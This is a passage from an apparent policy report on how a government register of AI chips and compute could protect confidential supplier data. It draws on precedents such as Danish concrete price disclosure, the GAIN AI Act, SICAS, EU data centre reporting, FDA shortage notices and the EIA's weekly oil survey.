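These methods protect published figures. The individual reports need legal protection, partly because companies that don't trust an agency may send it poor data. The Government Analysis Function gives this as a reason for strict secrecy even where reporting is compulsory.

Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 makes it an offence for staff at the Office for National Statistics to disclose information that identifies a person or organisation, unless an exemption applies. This includes information that a reader could deduce by combining a table with other published sources. The Statistics of Trade Act requires statisticians to get a business's written consent before publishing a table that would reveal its information.

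A US Geological Survey employee who leaks a company's data can be fined, dismissed and imprisoned for up to a year. Those penalties might not deter everyone with access to a chip register, because advance knowledge of Nvidia's shipments could be worth a lot of money to a trader. The agency running the register would also need to limit access and log who viewed which data. A separate confidentiality clause covers data collected under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but the president can override it.

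Anyone can ask a US agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The law has nine exemptions, and two of them protect mining companies' data. One covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the other covers geological information such as maps of ore reserves. Of these two, only the trade secrets exemption could protect a chip register. USGS staff handling a request have to separate the parts of a record they can reasonably release from the exempt parts, so a request for chip data might still lead to a partial release.

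Two totals can together reveal a supplier's figure even if neither does alone. The Government Analysis Function describes an agency that has published an industry's total turnover and then receives a freedom-of-information request for the combined turnover of all but one of the businesses. If the agency answers, the requester can subtract to find the missing company's turnover. An agency would face the same risk with chip data if it had published a total for five designers and somebody asked for the total without Nvidia. It would have to check each answer against everything it had already released.

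Confidentiality rules can also restrict releases to other agencies, or even to other units within the same agency, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology. USGS allows another office to see company data if it has a justified need, signs a form and follows the same confidentiality rules. A chip agency would need an arrangement like this before an emergency, with a list of the offices that could see individual reports. Otherwise officials could spend the first days of the crisis getting legal advice on whether departments may share the data.

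## What harm could publication do?

An agency has to know whether anyone could use a figure to do harm before it decides how to disguise it. Published data could help sellers keep prices high, weaken a company in negotiations, prompt buyers to hoard, or help spies and attackers. Each of these harms comes from different data, so the agency shouldn't rely on a blanket claim of commercial secrecy to decide what to withhold.

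### How Denmark raised the price of concrete

In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish what producers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged. Builders could already see list prices, but producers also gave large, confidential discounts. The authority hoped that builders who knew about other customers' discounts would demand the same.

*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) describes how the authority collected invoice prices for two standard grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. Roughly every quarter, it published each plant's list price, average price and average of its five lowest prices, usually three months late. Within a year, average prices had risen by 15% to 20%, while general inflation was 1% to 2%.

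The change was clearest around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city. The authority published January's prices on 8 April 1994 and April's on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at the four plants serving the city rose by 20% to 25%. Those prices had varied by as much as 30% around their average, but by the end of the study they varied by only 2% to 4%.

An invented example shows why secrecy had kept prices down. Suppose a plant sells 100 loads at a profit of 200 kroner each, earning 20,000 kroner. If it secretly cuts its price by 50 kroner and wins 50 more loads from a rival, it earns 22,500. If the rival sees the discount and matches it, the plant is back to 100 loads and earns only 15,000. Once plants expect rivals to find out, they have little reason to offer discounts and can stop without any agreement.

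Albaek and his co-authors looked for other explanations. Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but production was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity, so a capacity shortage is unlikely. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper.

The study had no control group, because the authority refused to share its earlier price data and no comparable prices were available from other regions. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the timing of the price rise in Aarhus is hard to explain by anything other than publication. Prices also rose much less around Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the plants. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996, after concluding that real prices had moved closer to list prices only because they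 had risen.

### Why have some disclosure rules lowered prices?

In 2012, Chile made petrol stations post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The website covered Santiago first and the rest of the country over the next four months, which let Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure*, separate its effect from other changes. Margins rose by 9% on average. If the margin were a tenth of the pump price, drivers would have paid about 0.9% more.

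The effect on margins varied widely between neighbourhoods. Luco used data from a smartphone app to find where drivers looked up prices. Margins rose least where drivers searched most, and even fell in some of those areas. Stations everywhere could watch their rivals' prices, but an expensive station lost customers where enough drivers were also comparing prices.

Results from other countries fit this explanation reasonably well. The Italian and Israeli results come from studies that Luco summarises.

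| Market | What became public | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Each plant's invoice prices | Prices up 15% to 20% |
| Chilean petrol | Each station's price, on a website | Margins up 9% on average |
| German petrol and diesel | Each station's price, through apps and websites | Prices appear to have fallen by 1% to 2% |
| Italian motorway petrol | Nearby stations' prices, on road signs | Margins down 20% |
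| Israeli supermarkets | Prices, online | Prices converged quickly and fell months later |

The effect in Italy may have been so large because drivers saw the signs without having to search. Petrol stations also display their prices at the roadside, so rivals learned less from disclosure than they did in Denmark, where it exposed private discounts.

Short studies can miss harm that develops slowly. Luco cites research on Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to announce the next day's prices and took twelve years to learn to use the system to coordinate prices.

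Giving the data to only some sellers isn't a reliable fix either. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol antitrust case in which one company lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. Competition weakened and margins rose. A company can't react to rival prices it can't see, which, the study argues, commits it to its own price. An agency collecting data on AI chips should therefore be wary of offering detailed results only to companies that contribute.

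### Could AI chip companies do the same?

The GPU rental market resembles the Danish concrete market in some ways. Completed H100 rentals in 2026 cost about 22% less than the median advertised price, close to the average Danish discounts of 25% to 31%. But dozens of companies rent out GPUs, so they would find it harder to coordinate than four concrete plants would.

Memory is a more worrying case, because two of its three main makers, Samsung and SK Hynix (then called Hynix), pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices. A report that gave each maker's prices would greatly help anyone who wanted to fix prices again.

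Price reports would help buyers of computing power less than they helped Italian drivers. Microsoft and OpenAI negotiate with several suppliers and already know roughly what compute costs. A university that wants 64 GPUs for a month knows much less, but a market average would give it most of the information it needs.

Compulsory reporting could help a cartel more than the companies' own efforts to share prices. Danish producers had a trade association that could have collected prices, but Albaek and colleagues point out that a company giving secret discounts would have had a strong reason to lie to it. Government audits solve that problem for the sellers, so the checks that make a chip register trustworthy would also make its prices more useful for collusion.

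Competition law mainly targets agreements between companies, so it wouldn't normally stop an agency from publishing figures that companies were legally required to report. Its tests for private exchanges of information between companies are still a useful guide to the harm publication could do. Enforcers ask whether the data describe the past or the future, whether they identify individual companies, whether customers can see them too, and how concentrated the market is. EU law generally treats an exchange of intended future prices between competitors as illegal regardless of its effect. US courts usually weigh the effects of an exchange, unless it is part of an agreement to fix prices.

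Until 2023, US guidance for health-care providers, which other industries also followed, described surveys that enforcers would normally not challenge. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute, with none accounting for more than 25% of any figure. Nvidia's share of AI compute shipments is more than two and a half times the 25% limit. The Danish case also suggests that a three-month delay is too short for price data.

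Companies can coordinate on output as well as prices. In 1992 the European Commission banned an exchange that let tractor makers in Britain see one another's sales volumes, even though they weren't sharing prices. Publishing only the total for all companies is safer than publishing each company's figures. Suppose three memory makers each hold output down to 100, and one secretly raises its own to 120. If each company's figures were published, the other two would know immediately which one had done it. If only the total of 320 were published, they would know that someone had produced more but couldn't be sure who. With only two companies, each could work out the other's output by subtracting its own from the total.

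Publishing output totals is even less risky during a shortage, because factories are already full and no company is holding output back. The risk grows once companies have spare capacity, or if the agency publishes their expansion plans. Three memory makers that could see one another's plans for the next two years might all decide to add less capacity.

### What would the GAIN AI Act have revealed?

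The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have given American customers first refusal on advanced chips that a company wanted to sell to China or certain other countries. The seller would have had to give notice of the pending deal and wait at least 15 business days, so that Americans would know the chips were for sale and could claim them.

The versions differed on what the notice had to contain. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), filed in September, required the price and quantity, and BIS would have set up an online portal where American buyers could see them. The US Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) required a public notice but exempted sellers from disclosing customers' identities, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. BIS would have settled the details, but the notice would probably have had to state the quantity, because an American buyer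 could ask for all of it.

Critics said public notice of pending deals would weaken American sellers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that it would probably push down the price of US chips around the world. Foreign chipmakers could use the notices in their own negotiations without revealing anything in return.

If a buyer in Brazil is about to pay $30,000 for a chip and sees a notice offering the same chip to a Chinese company for $25,000, it will ask for $25,000. But this problem applies mainly to the House version, because the Senate's would have let the seller hide the price. Brookings doesn't discuss the Senate's protections. It also objects that a Chinese buyer would offer less if an American buyer could take the deal away at the last minute. The right of first refusal would have that effect even if nobody published anything.

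The argument about foreign rivals is stronger. If Nvidia had to publish a notice that it was about to sell 50,000 chips in China, Huawei would learn that a large customer was in the market, even if the notice left out the price. Huawei would not have to publish its own deals. Any national reporting law has this weakness if it requires details of individual sales to be published, but Huawei would learn much less from a quarterly total for all suppliers.

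Supporters thought that access to chips outweighed the drawbacks. The House amendment said that American companies, including start-ups, were waiting many months or longer for the latest chips while sellers exported them. In remarks quoted in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the bill, said it would bar exports to China while Americans were still waiting for the same chips. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reports that Microsoft supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. One would expect those positions from a large buyer of chips and from the companies that sell them.

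The Senate put the measure in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but lawmakers left it out of the final version that December. Congress now seems to have moved on to other measures. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three of them to this year's defence bill. One is Banks's AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another is the Chip Security Act, so location tracking for exported chips is much closer to becoming law. The separate GAIN AI bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

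### The China licence release

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published details of Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China. Such details are normally confidential, but Mast relied on his authority as chairman under the Export Control Reform Act. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

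The release also named buyers. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Alibaba now knows that Tencent got approval for twice as many chips, and Huawei knows which companies wanted large numbers of American chips. It is too early to measure any commercial damage, but it may be small, because approval doesn't guarantee delivery and Nvidia has since said it stopped selling its licensed H200s.

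The total alone would have been enough for a debate about how many chips China should get. It would not have shown one of Mast's main points, that some of the chips were for companies on the US military's list of Chinese military companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Naming customers can therefore serve the public in a particular case, but it also harms later reporting, because any company that files a report now has to consider that a committee chairman might publish it.

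### Can news of a shortage make it worse?

Buyers who expect a shortage may order early, and their orders can cause one. Suppose ten AI developers together rent 9,000 of the 10,000 GPUs available in a region, and each expects to need another 200 in three months. Officials then report that only 10% of the GPUs are free, so all ten developers try to reserve their 200 at once. They want 2,000 GPUs, but only 1,000 are free, so the region sells out immediately. The reserved GPUs may sit idle for three months while a newcomer can't rent any.

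This has happened with other goods. In September 2021, BP was short of lorry drivers, and reports that it would have to ration deliveries to some British petrol stations set off panic buying. Within days, the Petrol Retailers Association said that about two-thirds of its members' stations had run dry. The country still had plenty of fuel, but getting it to the pumps was difficult, and motorists filling half-full tanks made that much harder.

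The evidence for AI chips is less direct. Buyers double-booked ordinary chips after the pandemic, and Chinese companies reportedly rushed to secure compute abroad before the US restrictions of November 2026. Both groups expected scarcity without needing an official statistic. Buyers learn most of what they need to know about a shortage from rising prices and refused orders, so a published figure would do the most harm if it revealed a problem they hadn't noticed.

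Withholding official figures doesn't prevent alarm. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes rumours in September 2025 that Nvidia's H100s and H200s had sold out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that "everything is sold out". The company later distinguished between chips for sale and cloud capacity for rent, but the remark had already added to worries about supply. Regular public figures for each might have cleared up the confusion sooner.

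Policies that depend on the published figures can cause more hoarding than the figures themselves. Under the GAIN AI Act, a seller with a backlog of American orders could not have exported the same chips to China. An American company could have ordered more than it needed just to keep chips from a Chinese rival. The Senate's drafters seem to have anticipated something like this, because they told BIS to write rules for purchase requests made in bad faith.

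### Would a list of sites help attackers?

A list of every large data centre's address, owner and number of chips would help a saboteur choose a target and a spy decide whose employees to recruit. Much of this is already public for the largest sites, so removing a famous data centre's address from an official table would protect very little.

Outsiders usually can't tell which buildings matter most. The US electricity grid had a similar problem in 2014, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported a federal analysis that found attackers could black out most of the country by destroying just nine important substations. Anyone can see a substation from the road, so the sensitive information was which nine to attack, and the newspaper did not name them.

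For AI compute, the equivalent would be a list of which sites trained the newest models, which stored their weights, or which had no backup. Publication would also put smaller sites at greater risk, because some are unknown to the public and have weaker security. A smuggler would want the inspection records, particularly those showing which sites nobody had visited for a year.

Some of these risks exist even if the agency publishes nothing. Eastland reports that Nvidia is about to require foreign neoclouds to use software that can track the location of their chips for US government audits. Those records would be valuable to hackers. Officials should collect exact locations only if they can protect them, and they could store tenants' names separately from site addresses so that one stolen file wouldn't contain both.

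Rival governments would learn much less from national totals. China can already read Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, and an official figure of 70% or 74% would hardly change its plans. Frequent figures on spare capacity are more sensitive, because a sudden drop could reveal that a government had begun a large secret project or that an attack had succeeded. If a country has only one large data centre, publishing its national total would reveal that site's figure.

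### Which data should stay private?

| Data | Who could misuse it | Should the agency publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller's real prices | Rival sellers | No |
| Average price across many sellers | Sellers, but with difficulty | Yes; private indices already do |
| Pending deals and expansion plans | Rivals and customers | No |
| Named customers and their orders | Rival suppliers, rival customers and spies | Only for a specific public purpose |
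| Exact sites, chip counts and tenants | Spies, attackers and smugglers | Only what owners have already announced |
| Free capacity and waiting times | Buyers inclined to hoard | Yes, as broad averages on a fixed schedule |
| Last quarter's total shipments | Very few people | Yes |
| A large country's total stock | Rival governments, to a small extent | Yes, rounded |

Most of the harm would come from publishing prices, customers' names and exact sites, because each lets somebody act against a particular company or building. A total for the previous quarter doesn't single out a company or building, but it can become sensitive if the agency breaks it down too finely. For example, the figure for AI chips shipped to Thailand in March might be a single customer's order.

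The public could therefore follow the growth of supply without seeing most of the dangerous data. In an emergency, officials would also need names and locations, so the agency most needs to collect the fields that would do the most harm if published.

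## How has supply reporting worked in practice?

Those are also the fields suppliers are least willing to report. Five reporting systems in other industries, ranging from a voluntary club to a compulsory weekly survey enforced with fines, give some idea of what companies will report and what makes them stop.

### The chip industry's own count

In 1994 chipmakers began pooling their capacity figures in a programme called Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics, or SICAS. Membership was voluntary and open to any chipmaker, and trade associations in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States supported the programme. It had 27 members by August 2009 (SICAS, 2009).

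Every quarter, each member reported how many wafers its factories could process in a week and how many they had started. Members assumed a factory could run 24 hours a day, all year, so their capacity figures were comparable. They left out work they had contracted to other chipmakers, which kept two members from counting the same wafer.

Members sent their figures to outside firms, and a central compiler added up the results. Only the compilers could see more detailed figures. Members and the public could see only world totals, which were published about seven weeks after the quarter ended. These totals showed the industry recovering from the financial crisis in the second quarter of 2009, when the share of capacity in use rose from 55.6% to 76.7%. For wafers made in foundries, it rose from about 50% to 83%.

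TSMC, its smaller Taiwanese rival UMC and the memory maker Nanya left the SICAS capacity survey in 2011. In February 2012 the US Semiconductor Industry Association, which published the results in the United States, announced that the report would end, blaming "significant changes" in participation. TSMC told EE Times that it considered detailed capacity figures, such as those for each generation of chip technology, trade secrets. UMC said it left because TSMC had. It would have been the only Taiwanese foundry in the survey, and the results would have reflected "a data pool of one", according to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012).

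UMC's explanation shows how a voluntary survey can collapse, as each departure gives the next company a stronger reason to leave. Suppose five foundries have capacities of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5. While all of them report, the second-largest accounts for 20% of the total. If the largest leaves, the second-largest's share rises to 40%, and a rival can estimate its capacity much more closely. If the second-largest then leaves too, the third-largest accounts for half.

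The departures were clearly the immediate cause of the closure, but SICAS had been losing coverage for years. An analyst quoted by EE Times estimated that it covered 88% of the world's chipmaking capacity in the 1990s, 70% just before the Taiwanese companies left and 57% afterwards. SICAS had therefore survived more than half of the decline before they left. Losing the two largest foundries at once did more damage because, according to Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011), it made comparisons with earlier quarters invalid in most categories.

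TSMC and UMC still published their capacity in their quarterly results, so analysts could add those figures to the SICAS total and get something close to the old series. TSMC evidently didn't mind the public knowing its overall capacity, so SICAS might have kept it as a member by asking for that number alone. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the association's attempt to bring TSMC back failed.

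In the same week, Intel and AMD confirmed that they had stopped contributing to a separate programme that pools monthly chip sales. Both said they no longer found it valuable to take part.

SICAS is the closest of these systems to an AI chip count, because TSMC makes the logic die for nearly every AI chip. SICAS's confidentiality rules were about as strict as such rules can be, but TSMC still left. A government that wanted TSMC's figures for each generation would be unwise to rely on voluntary reporting.

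### The American request of 2021

Less than ten years after SICAS closed, the US government needed much of the same information. A chip shortage had forced carmakers to halt production, and officials couldn't tell which chips were causing the stoppages. On 24 September 2021 the Commerce Department published a questionnaire for chipmakers, distributors and buyers around the world, with a deadline of 8 November.

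Replying was voluntary, as the US Department of Commerce repeated when it presented the results. But the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had warned companies that she would find a way to compel them if they didn't cooperate. To compel them, she would probably have had to use section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

The department asked producers about inventories, backlogs and delivery times. It also asked them to name the three largest customers for each product and estimate each customer's share of sales. Most of the objections were to this request, because a foundry's customers compete with one another and trust it to keep their plans secret. TSMC said in October that it would not reveal sensitive information about its customers. The South Korean government raised similar concerns with the US government on behalf of Samsung and SK Hynix.

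All three companies replied by the deadline. TSMC said its answers disclosed no customer-specific data, and the two Korean companies also reportedly withheld confidential details about their customers. The threat of compulsion was enough to get replies from them, but not an answer to the most sensitive question. In January 2022 the department said it was still pursuing companies that had sent nothing or given less complete answers than their peers. It seems never to have carried out its threat to compel answers.

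More than 150 companies, including nearly every major chip producer, responded to the US Department of Commerce's request for information on the semiconductor supply chain, according to the department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. A compliance rate can't be calculated because the request went to the whole industry rather than a fixed list of companies.

The best-known finding was that the median stock of chips among buyers who replied had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. A two- or three-week factory closure abroad could therefore stop an American plant and send its workers home. But the figure covered only the chips that buyers found hardest to get, so it would have been low even if other chips had been plentiful. *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* (Knight, 2022) reported that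 the figure came from just 25 companies.

The data were also old when the department published them, as the newest were from September, about four months earlier. By then, a company with five days' stock would have used it up and replaced it more than 20 times. The delay didn't matter much in a shortage that lasted two years, but it would have been far too long in an emergency that lasted weeks.

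The department's statement that chip factories had been running at over 90% of capacity came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, not from its own questionnaire. In its written summary, the department put median demand at up to 17% above the 2019 level, but in its prepared remarks it said 20%.

The most useful result was probably that officials learned which chips were scarce. The worst shortages were in chips made with older manufacturing technology, such as the simple controllers used in cars and medical devices. SICAS had collected separate capacity figures for several generations of that technology. If it had continued, officials would already have had a decade of data and needed to ask for much less.

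The department used the results to press Congress for $52 billion in subsidies for American chip factories, which Congress approved in July 2022. The findings can't have contributed much to that decision, because the Senate had already passed a bill with the same amount three months before the department sent out its questions. The department also promised to look into claims of unusually high prices for the scarcest chips.

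A questionnaire about AI chips could be far shorter, because a few designers sell a few dozen models, whereas the 2021 shortage involved a huge range of cheap components and buyers in dozens of industries. The same three companies would raise the same objection about customers. But an agency could partly avoid this by asking TSMC only how many wafers it had processed for each designer, and asking the designers for the names of their buyers.

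### Europe's data centres

The EU made its system compulsory from the start. Its energy efficiency law and a more detailed regulation of March 2024 require a yearly report from every data centre whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough for around 400 H100s. Operators report their electricity and water use, equipment and data traffic. The first reports, for 2023, were due on 15 September 2024, according to the trade association EUDCA, and later ones are due each 15 May.

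By June 2025, 770 data centres had reported. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, puts this at 35% of the estimated 2,199 data centres in the EU. Both totals include an unknown number of sites too small to have to report, so 35% is not the compliance rate, although newspapers and campaigners have treated it as one. Only 608 of the 770 were known to be above the reporting threshold.

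| If this many of the 2,199 sites had to report | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| All of them | 28% |
| Three-quarters | 37% |
| Half | 55% |

According to the assessment, nobody can calculate the true compliance rate, because no country could say how many data centres it had. Compliance was poor on any plausible assumption about that number, and the Commission couldn't list who had failed to report.

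The missing sites may also have been larger than average. The 757 sites with usable electricity figures used an average of 19.8 million kilowatt-hours each, or about 15 terawatt-hours in total. The International Energy Agency estimated that all EU data centres used 68 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site. The data centres' reports would then have covered 22% of electricity use, compared with 35% of sites. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the agency's estimate may include small server rooms, but a similar gap in a register of AI chips would be serious.

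Reporting rates varied widely between countries under the same EU duty. In Germany 73% of the estimated number of data centres reported, compared with 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. Germany had also written the duty into national law, with a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. Ireland had trouble setting up a system to collect the data. Six countries contributed no usable data. One of them, Estonia, sent ranges for three data centres, but the researchers excluded the ranges because they needed exact figures.

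Many operators had an understandable reason for the gaps in their reporting. More than half of the sites that reported rent out space, power and cooling to other companies, which bring their own servers. The operator may not be able to see what those servers are doing, and its contracts may forbid it to tell anyone. Malaysian officials have the same problem with the country's data centres. A reporting rule would work better if it applied to the owner of the servers rather than the owner of the building.

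The researchers judged about 77% of the sites' reports reliable. Some operators entered figures that implied their equipment ran at full power for more than the 8,760 hours in a year. The averages look wrong too. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of computing equipment that used 15.5 million kilowatt-hours, which is equivalent to running at full power for only about 905 hours, or 10% of the year. Dividing the median figures gives about 48%. A few operators entering watts instead of kilowatts could produce such a gap, and the researchers suspected mistakes with units elsewhere in the data. An automatic check on the form would have caught the worst of these errors before operators submitted it.

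The EU's register has another weakness, which matters more for AI. Operators had to report the capacity of their servers, but the researchers warned that the measure may have been too vague and unable to capture the performance of servers with GPUs, the hardware an AI agency would want to count.

The public sees even less than the Commission does, because the European Commission's online dashboard shows only aggregated data and Article 5 of the regulation makes all information about an individual data centre confidential. In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced that article to the consultation on the draft. The December 2023 draft said only that the Commission would publish aggregated data. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope each proposed the same additional article, and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission told the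 journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

Officials feared that operators would stop reporting if anyone could read their figures, according to people close to the Commission. The promise of full secrecy didn't secure compliance, since many sites still didn't report, but nobody knows how many would have reported without it. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, and several thought it conflicted with a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. In May 2026 members of the European Parliament called for the clause's removal, but the Commission signalled that it would keep it largely intact, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

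The reports have at least led to a rating scheme, which the Commission adopted in September 2026. Unless the European Parliament or the EU's member governments object, each site above the threshold will get a public label, the first by 15 August 2027. The label will grade energy and water efficiency from A to G, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) reports that the Commission is also consulting on minimum standards until 14 December.

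The label won't show how much computing power a site has. Its energy grade is based on the ratio of a site's total electricity use to the amount that reaches its computers, so a site with 1,000 H100s and one with 100,000 could both get an A. InfoCom notes that each site's total electricity use will remain unpublished.

### Warnings of drug shortages

Many older injectable drugs that American hospitals depend on have only two or three makers, and some have one, so they are a good test of reporting with very few suppliers. If one factory shuts down, the others often can't make up the shortfall for months.

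Until 2012, US law required a company to give advance notice only if it was the sole maker of one of certain critical drugs and was about to stop making it. In July 2012 Congress extended the duty to every maker of such drugs and to temporary interruptions. The company has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) six months ahead or, if it couldn't have known that early, as soon as practicable. The FDA can then speed up the approval of a new production line, allow imports or ask other makers to produce more.

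New drug shortages fell sharply, though the size of the drop depends on whose count is used. The University of Utah's Drug Information Service keeps its own count, which draws on reports from pharmacists.

| New shortages | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | Change, 2011 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 251 | 117 | 44 | −82% |
| University of Utah | 267 | 204 | 140 | −48% |

The law can't explain all of this. The FDA's count more than halved in 2012, when the law was in force for less than half the year. In October 2011, President Obama had ordered the agency to seek earlier warnings, and the number of notices rose about sixfold soon afterwards. Several large factories had closed production lines in 2010 and 2011 because of quality problems, so some recovery was likely anyway. The FDA also began to use its other powers more actively.

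The FDA said that it prevented 282 shortages in 2012. Early notice must have helped with many of them, since the agency can't respond to an interruption it hasn't heard about, but it's hard to verify a count of shortages that never happened. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that the number of ongoing shortages had kept rising even as fewer new ones began, because many old ones hadn't ended. In early 2024, when manufacturers still had a duty to report, pharmacists counted a record of more than 300 active shortages. Reporting gave officials time to act without giving manufacturers a reason to build spare capacity.

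The penalty for failing to report an interruption is very mild. The FDA sends the company a letter and, unless it accepts the company's explanation, publishes the letter and the reply, but it imposes no fine. The agency can't state a compliance rate, because it usually discovers an unreported interruption only if a shortage follows.

The FDA publishes far more detail than a statistical agency would. Its shortage list names the drug, the manufacturer and usually the reason. It publishes this detail because hospitals need to know which product is affected, so a total would be useless to them. But the law lets the FDA withhold a notice if publishing it would harm public health, for instance by causing hoarding.

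A similar rule could work for AI chips. It could require TSMC, the three memory makers and the main packaging firms to warn an agency within days of any event likely to cut deliveries, such as an earthquake or a failed production line. These notices wouldn't include customer information, so they would avoid a repeat of the 2021 dispute. They would reveal a fall in supply but not how much compute exists, and they wouldn't help in an emergency that started with a sudden advance in AI rather than a disruption to production.

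### The weekly oil count

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, American officials found that they depended on oil companies for figures on the country's fuel supplies, and much of the public suspected the companies of exaggerating the shortage. Congress made reporting compulsory in 1974. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), an independent statistical agency within the Department of Energy, has run a weekly survey since the late 1970s.

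The EIA sends its weekly forms to the larger refiners, importers, pipeline operators and storage companies. They report how many barrels they hold, process and import. The reporting week ends at 7 a.m. on Friday, forms are due by Monday evening, and the EIA normally publishes totals on Wednesday morning. Companies that don't file can face a civil fine for each day of delay. If a form is late, the EIA estimates the missing figures from that company's recent reports.

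The EIA can work so fast because it doesn't ask everyone every week. It chooses enough large companies to cover about 90% of each activity and scales up their answers with a ratio from its slower monthly survey:

weekly total = sample's figure this week × (monthly total ÷ sample's monthly figure)

Suppose the whole industry held 100 million barrels at the last monthly count, and the companies in the weekly sample held 90 million of them. If the sample reports 88.2 million this week, the estimated total is 88.2 × (100 ÷ 90), or 98 million. The method assumes that the smaller companies' stocks have changed by the same percentage as the larger ones'. The monthly survey later shows how far off this assumption was, and the EIA corrects the ratio.

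The monthly figures can also be checked against each other, as those in a chip register would need to be. Crude oil produced and imported should equal crude refined, exported and added to stocks. For years the totals didn't match, and the EIA published the difference as an "adjustment", which sometimes exceeded a million barrels a day. Part of the difference arose because companies were blending other light liquids into crude oil and selling the mixture as crude, so more crude seemed to be used than had been produced. In 2023 the EIA began to show those added liquids separately. A persistent gap in a chip register might likewise come from how companies describe their products.

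The United States has about 130 refineries, and a few companies own roughly half of the capacity. Some regions have very few reporting companies. The EIA protects each company's form but doesn't apply suppression rules to the weekly totals, and it warns companies on the forms that a knowledgeable reader may be able to estimate one company's figure. Lithium producers and meatpackers get much more protection. Oil companies have reported under these rules for decades, which is decent evidence that publishing quantities quickly needn't ruin companies in a concentrated industry. Quantities in barrels are also safer to publish than the plant-level invoice prices that helped Danish concrete producers.

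Oil prices often move within minutes of the report's publication, and officials rely on it when they consider releasing oil from the government's emergency reserve. It is harder to show that the report has made fuel cheaper or shortages shorter, because there is no comparable country without such figures.

In June 2022 an electrical fault damaged the EIA's servers and delayed its report by a week, while petrol prices were at a record high. An agency that expects to supply figures in an emergency needs backup servers.

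Oil differs from AI chips in three important ways. Barrels of crude are roughly interchangeable, while chips differ greatly in computing power. Refiners use up their crude and have to replace it, whereas a chip stays in use for years, so a weekly count of chips would change slowly and be useful mostly for tracking new ones. And no oil company has two-thirds of the market, as Nvidia does. But the EIA's combination of a quick sample and a slower full count would still suit AI chips well, because the five largest designers account for over 90% of output.

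### Conditions for success

| System | Legal force | Suppliers | Compliance | What the public got | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICAS | Voluntary | 27 members in 2009 | Coverage of world capacity fell from 88% to 57% | World totals each quarter | Closure in 2012 |
| US chip request, 2021 | Voluntary, with a threat | Open to the whole industry | Over 150 replies, some without customer details | One summary | More support for subsidies already proposed |
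| EU data centres | Compulsory | About 2,199 sites, some exempt | 770 reports, some from exempt sites | Aggregates only | Efficiency labels due in 2027 |
| US drug notices | Compulsory, but no fines | Often one to three per drug | Unknown | Named drugs and makers | Fewer new shortages, partly for other reasons |
| US weekly oil survey | Compulsory, with fines | About 130 refineries, plus importers, pipelines and storage | High | Totals within five days | Regular use for over 40 years |

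Five systems in such different industries can't show exactly how much each condition contributed. Some patterns are still fairly clear.

Legal compulsion matters most when the largest supplier has something to lose by reporting. TSMC could leave SICAS and decide what to leave out in 2021. But the EU's experience shows that a legal duty achieves little if nobody enforces it. The drug notices worked reasonably well with almost no penalty, perhaps because drugmakers depend on the FDA for approvals and don't want to annoy it. BIS has some of the same influence over Nvidia, which needs its export licences, but Amazon and Google need much less from BIS for chips they use in the US.

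Companies are more likely to answer honestly when the question is narrow. Oil companies can report barrels, and drugmakers can report an interruption, from records they already keep. The 2021 questionnaire covered so much that companies could answer most of it and skip the part they disliked. In the EU, operators had to supply figures that their tenants held, in units that some operators misread.

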